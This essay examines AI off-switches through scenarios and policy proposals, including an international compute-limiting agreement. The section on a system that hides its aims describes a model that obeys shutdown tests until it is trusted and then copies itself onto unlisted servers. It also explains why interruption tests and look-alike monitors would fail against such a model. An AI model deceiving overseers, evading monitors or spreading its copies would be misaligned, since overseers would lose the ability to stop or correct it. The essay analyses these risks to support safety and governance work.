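Suppose a water company tells its AI agent to cut costs, and the agent switches to a cheaper mix of chemicals that is unsafe in hot weather. The agent isn't trying to deceive anyone. Sensors that it can't alter raise an alarm, and the treated water will take several hours to reach the first homes. The duty manager cuts the power to the one server where the agent runs, and staff operate the valves by hand until engineers have found the fault.

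Interruption is the main safeguard here, but it depends on limits on computing access. If the agent had been able to rent other servers, the manager might not have known what to switch off. Limits on learning matter less, although frozen weights would make it easier for the engineers to reproduce the mistake.

Noticing the danger is probably the hardest part of stopping an AI in time. Anthropic discovered its four security incidents only afterwards, although the models hadn't tried to hide anything, so a better off-switch would have made no difference.

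### A system that hides its aims

Dung and Mai describe a system that pretends to share people's goals so that they will deploy it or make it more capable, then causes harm once they can no longer prevent it. Suppose such a model works as a researcher at an AI company. The company tests the off-switch every week, and the model stops every time, because resisting too early would give it away. After two years, staff trust it enough to let it manage the company's servers. By the time they notice something wrong, copies of the model are running on machines that nobody has listed.

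Interruption offers almost no protection in this scenario. Even a hundred successful tests of interruption wouldn't show how the model behaves when it could resist successfully, because resistance would have failed in every test.

The company could have a second AI watch the first, but both might miss the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. It also notes that a model used as a judge favours models that resemble it. A monitor from another developer might be more independent. Changing how the company trains the first AI might also fail. Dung and Mai think that a strong, early tendency to deceive could defeat five of the seven alignment techniques they reviewed.

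Freezing a model's weights after testing keeps it from storing new skills in its weights, but doesn't remove an aim it acquired in training. Limits on computing access delay the point at which the model could successfully resist being stopped, but two years of good behavior would give people a reason to relax the limits.

The most dependable protection is not to train a model capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that people have to stop development before dangerous systems exist. After that, governments would have to control the computers that could run such systems as well as those that could train them, which would require more invasive measures.

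### Many agents acting quickly across companies

Suppose 200 companies use AI agents to trade electricity, and one agent finds a trick that earns money but strains the power grid. Other agents copy it, and the number using it doubles every ten minutes. If people need an hour to notice the problem and agree on what to do, the number grows by a factor of 64 in that time. If slow, monitored gateways between the companies stretched the doubling time to two hours, it would grow by a factor of only 1.4.

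No single person can stop all these agents. If each company has a 95% chance of stopping its own agents promptly, the chance that all 200 succeed is about 1 in 29,000. On average, ten companies' agents keep running, and they can teach the trick to any agents that the other companies restart.

Limits on access help most here, because they slow the spread enough for people to respond. Part of the stop would also have to be automatic, like the pauses that Tomašev and colleagues propose when transactions suddenly jump. Freezing the weights wouldn't prevent agents from copying the trick through messages and shared notes, but checking or deleting those notes would slow the copying.

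### Gradual dependence

Ten years later, the water company's agent has an excellent record, and the staff who could run the plant by hand have retired. Hospitals, freight companies and the electricity network have made similar changes. Researchers then find evidence that the AI systems running these services might be dangerous. Nobody has hidden anything, but the people in charge may decide not to act.

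Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and stopping the AI systems would cost $1 billion. Going by expected costs alone, stopping them is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 0.1%. If growing dependence on the systems raises the cost of stopping to $50 billion ten years later, that threshold rises to 5%. A warning of a 1% chance of disaster would have justified a stop at the start, but no longer does. Companies that would lose money from a stop also have a reason to dispute even the 1% estimate.

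McEachran (2026) writes in *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* that a kill switch could already disrupt daily work around the world, and advises organisations to plan for one. When Anthropic withdrew two models in June 2026, its customers could presumably turn to other companies' models for most tasks. They wouldn't have that choice if a stop covered every advanced model.

An off-switch is little use if shutting AI down would do more harm than people could accept. Early limits on access would help most, for example a rule that AI may run an essential service only if people can still run it without AI. Regular practice stops would preserve the skills needed to do so and show how disruptive a real stop would be. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* suggests that an off-switch could have several levels, covering different activities for different lengths of time. Acting on an uncertain warning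 would then cause less disruption.

Dependence also makes hidden aims more dangerous, because a system that waits becomes harder to remove every year.

### Would restricted systems lose to unrestricted ones?

A company that accepts these limits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe. In their extreme example, AI systems as capable as those of 2010 couldn't cause a catastrophe, but a proposal to build nothing better would fail because better systems are so valuable that many developers would build them anyway.

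*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) adds that even successful control may not last. As long as systems remain safe, researchers will keep making them more powerful, and may find that giving up a little control brings a lot of power.

The best reply is to apply the limits to everyone. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt, estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. They propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Computing power equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, could be used only in a monitored facility. People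 could keep using today's models.

Limits on computing power would not be enough by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third of the previous year's amount every year. At that rate, developers would need only 1/243 as much after five years, and ordinary computers might eventually be enough. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this part of their plan but see no alternative.

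A halt would be hard to carry out. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) compares several plans and finds that all of them need substantial control over AI computing power and most rely on measures that are far from ready. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the political will is missing. In September 2026 more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence. The government said this was not the right approach, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. On November 30 Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026), but governments could endorse that principle without limiting anything.

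The competition objection is strongest against limits on learning and access, which can make a system less useful in daily use. An external off-switch puts a company at fairly little disadvantage until someone uses it, so companies could install one without waiting for a treaty.

### Could a switch make people overconfident?

Colgan and colleagues found that US officials couldn't lawfully cut a rogue system's power quickly. Yet President Trump has said that we "always have something to stop them", as Scribner (2026) reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. People who believe in a kill switch that doesn't exist may take risks they would otherwise avoid.

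A switch that works could also have this effect. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody intervenes to stop AI from becoming more capable. A few years later, a more powerful system gets around the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned such systems in time.

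Cappelen and colleagues suggest that safety advocates use accidents and near-accidents to build support for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen, since an accident does direct harm and preventing it may hardly change the chance of a ban.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act, which suggests that a contained incident can lead to political action. But Cappelen and colleagues expect people to blame accidents on human error or on some feature that developers can correct. OpenAI improved its monitoring and isolation after the attack, which fits that prediction. Those repairs were sensible, but they don't address what a more capable system might do.

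### Who should hold the switch?

Hall writes in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that experts are still discussing what an emergency stop would involve and who would decide when to use it. Whoever could stop a country's AI systems could threaten every business and public service that relied on them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore asks how to protect an off-switch from people who want to use it to seize power. It also warns that false alarms could be costly and using the switch too late could be fatal.

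Dividing control among several people can reduce both false stops and missed emergencies. Suppose one person would wrongly press the switch in 2% of false alarms and fail to press it in 10% of real emergencies. If five such people decided independently and any three could order a stop, they would wrongly order one in about 1 in 13,000 false alarms and fail to order one in fewer than 1% of emergencies. However, reaching three people takes longer than reaching one, and a persuasive AI or a shared false report could mislead all five.

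Scher and colleagues accept that a government could abuse the powers their agreement requires, such as tracking chips and monitoring researchers. They would limit this danger through narrow powers, transparency and shared international control. Their main reply is that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might control a superintelligence that obeyed its makers.

That comparison is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but less so if it is decades away, because governments would hold these powers long before they needed them. The agreement would also start with only the United States and China on its governing council, so other countries would have to trust them. These worries hardly apply to a local stop, since a manager who can switch off the water company's own agent gains little power over anyone else.

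### Needless for safe systems and useless against superior ones?

An off-switch can be useful even if an AI shares people's goals, because the AI can still make mistakes. The water company's agent could have the goal of keeping everyone healthy and still misjudge how hot weather affects its chemicals.

The more serious doubt concerns systems far more capable than people. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom argued that limits on what an AI can do should only supplement efforts to give it the right goals. Yampolskiy (2020) is more pessimistic, arguing in *On Controllability of AI* that people can't fully control advanced AI, that isolation and off-switches are at best temporary, and that partial safety isn't enough when human existence is at stake. His argument concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. He accepts that a simple noughts and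 crosses program is fully controllable.

Cappelen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the long run, because any shutdown switch will sometimes fail. For example, a 0.1% risk of destruction each year compounds to about 63% over 1,000 years, but only about 2% over 20 years. A temporary safeguard is therefore worth having if people use the time to find a better one.

Partial safety can also be worth having. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the first very capable systems will have good goals, a 7% chance that they will have bad goals but people could still stop them, and a 3% chance that they will have bad goals and nobody could stop them. Without a stop, the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A stop that works 53% of the time in the 7% case would lower it to 6.3%. That is still far too high to call safe, but it is more than a third lower. Limits on learning and access could lower it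 further by preventing some systems from becoming too capable or too widespread to stop.
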